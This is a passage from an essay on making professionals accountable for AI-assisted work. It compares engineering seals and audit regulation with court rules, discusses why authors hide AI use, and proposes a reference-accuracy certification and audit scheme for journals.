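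Rudge could check the Deloitte report because the government had published it. Most consulting reports stay private, and a client may not check the footnotes closely when a report supports what it already wants to do. Consultants have no licensing board, so the contract has to name the signer and set the penalty. It could require a named partner to certify that every source exists and supports the claim it is cited for, with a refund if the certificate proves false. A client may also want to know about AI use before it agrees to a price or hands over confidential data. Like the patient's notice, that disclosure helps someone make a decision, so it belongs in the proposal, not the finished report.

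Company auditors have less need to borrow from the courts. In Britain a named partner signs the audit report, and the Financial Reporting Council inspects a selection of audits and can fine firms. Most of the evidence consists of invoices, bank confirmations and the auditors' own notes, which inspectors can see but outsiders cannot. Opening those files to rivals, as a court opens a brief to the other side, would expose the company's secrets. Courts might instead borrow random inspection from audit regulation, to find errors when no opponent looks for them.

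### Engineering: the seal

In the United States, a licensed engineer must seal many kinds of plans before anyone can build from them. The seal means that the engineer prepared or directed the work, and a state board can revoke the license of an engineer who seals plans without doing either. The seal is a stronger version of the lawyer's signature, and the requirement applies whatever software produced the drawing.

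The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered AI in Case 24-02, a hypothetical about an engineer who sealed AI-generated plans after only a high-level review. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board faulted the inadequate review, not the use of AI, and did not find a general duty to tell the client about the software. This is close to the Second Circuit's view in *Park* that lawyers don't need a rule on AI to know that their filings must be accurate.

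A second engineer can recalculate the load on a beam and look up the relevant clause of the building code, but she cannot confirm from her desk that the soil is as firm as the drawing assumes. The main danger in copying the courts would be relying on penalties after the fact. A judge can strike a bad brief before it does much harm, but a beam may fail years after the contractor installs it. If an engineer disclosed only that AI helped with the drawing, the permit office would not know which beam to check. For risky structures, a second engineer should repeat the key calculations before construction, and the seal should cover both the inputs and the result.

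### Why people hide their AI use

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and others. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust was lower still when somebody else exposed the AI use.

This gives people a reason to risk not disclosing. Suppose disclosure lowers readers' trust in an author by 10 points, and exposure by someone else lowers it by 20. If she thinks the chance of exposure is below one half, she loses less trust on average by not disclosing. For a journal article with accurate references, the chance of exposure is probably close to zero.

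The evidence is mixed. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a 2026 experiment in which readers of research summaries speculated about whether AI had written them when there was no disclosure. Disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust, although readers still rated summaries written entirely by AI the lowest. The penalty for disclosure may depend on how much the AI did and whether readers already suspect its use. A patient who expects her doctor to write personally may react differently from a computer scientist reading an abstract.

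Authors' fears about disclosing AI use also have some basis in how editors behave. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, found that cancer journals rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text substantially more often before peer review. Those manuscripts may have been worse for other reasons, and the study looked at detected text, not disclosure. Still, an author who hears of the result has little reason to disclose. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, writes that authors may fear being judged poorly whether they use AI to polish their English or submit awkward English without it.

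Disclosure burdens some authors more than others. In the medical education journals, 42 of the 51 articles with disclosures came from countries where English is not the native language. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that disclosing AI translation can reveal to reviewers that English is not an author's native language and invite bias. They suggest hiding such disclosures until the review is over.

An accuracy certification avoids most of this problem. If everyone signs the same statement, as under Florida's rule, no one can tell from the signature who used a chatbot.

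### A draft certification for journal articles

Journals already collect statements from authors about funding and conflicts of interest, so they could easily add one about references. The corresponding author, who deals with the journal on behalf of the others, could sign this:

> I certify that, for every work in the reference list, a named author has opened the work and confirmed that its title, authors and publication details are correct. Where we cite a work to support a claim, that author has read the relevant passage and believes it supports the claim. If we could not obtain a work, the reference gives the source through which we cite it. The attached list shows who checked each reference.

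The statement names specific actions and applies whether or not the authors used AI. The word "believes" protects an author who reads a paper carefully but misunderstands it, a point that Florida's rule leaves unclear. The list of checkers lets an editor ask the right person about a false reference and spares co-authors who had no part in it.

The second sentence covers the errors that better tools still make. Tay checked 100 references from two AI search tools built for researchers and found none invented, but such tools, like those for lawyers, can still misdescribe a real source. Journals should check the second sentence most strictly for review articles, which often inform clinical guidelines and had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references in Topaz's audit.

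Even with the certification, authors would need to disclose any use of AI that readers must know about to judge the research. If AI generated a data set or proposed the hypothesis, for example, that belongs in the methods section. But authors could stop reporting that a chatbot fixed their grammar.

### How to audit it

Software should first look up every submitted reference. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts a year with 50 references each. Zhao's automated matching left 1.54% of references unmatched before a final search of Google Scholar. At that rate, an editorial assistant would have about 770 references to look up by hand, which would take 64 hours at five minutes each. The assistant should ask the authors for a copy of any work that can't be found before anyone accuses them of making it up, because *Nature*'s journalists found many genuine works among the references that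 software had flagged.

A random sample is a poor way to find invented references. At Topaz's latest rate of one affected paper in 277, a sample of 200 papers would have about an even chance of containing none. Sampling works better for references that exist but don't support the claim. These are probably more common, and software cannot reliably detect them. Reviewers could take five citations from each of 200 accepted papers and read the cited passages. If 10% of the 1,000 citations didn't support their claims, the true rate would probably be within about two percentage points of that, though the margin could be slightly wider because citations in the same paper tend to be alike. At 15 minutes per citation, the work would take 250 hours, which a large publisher could spread across its journals.

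Penalties should depend on what the authors did. Authors who made an honest mistake could correct it without further consequences. If the named checker had plainly never opened the cited work, the editor could reject the paper. If the authors then invented a copy of the work, as the lawyers in *Mata* did, the editor should report them to their university. The publisher should release the yearly totals, including the number of references it checked, so that outsiders can calculate an error rate.

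Journals could also test more easily than courts whether the certification works. The submission website could show it to a random half of authors and the usual forms to the rest. Since the software already checks every manuscript, the publisher would only have to compare the two groups. It should count the errors in the manuscripts as first submitted, before editors ask for corrections.
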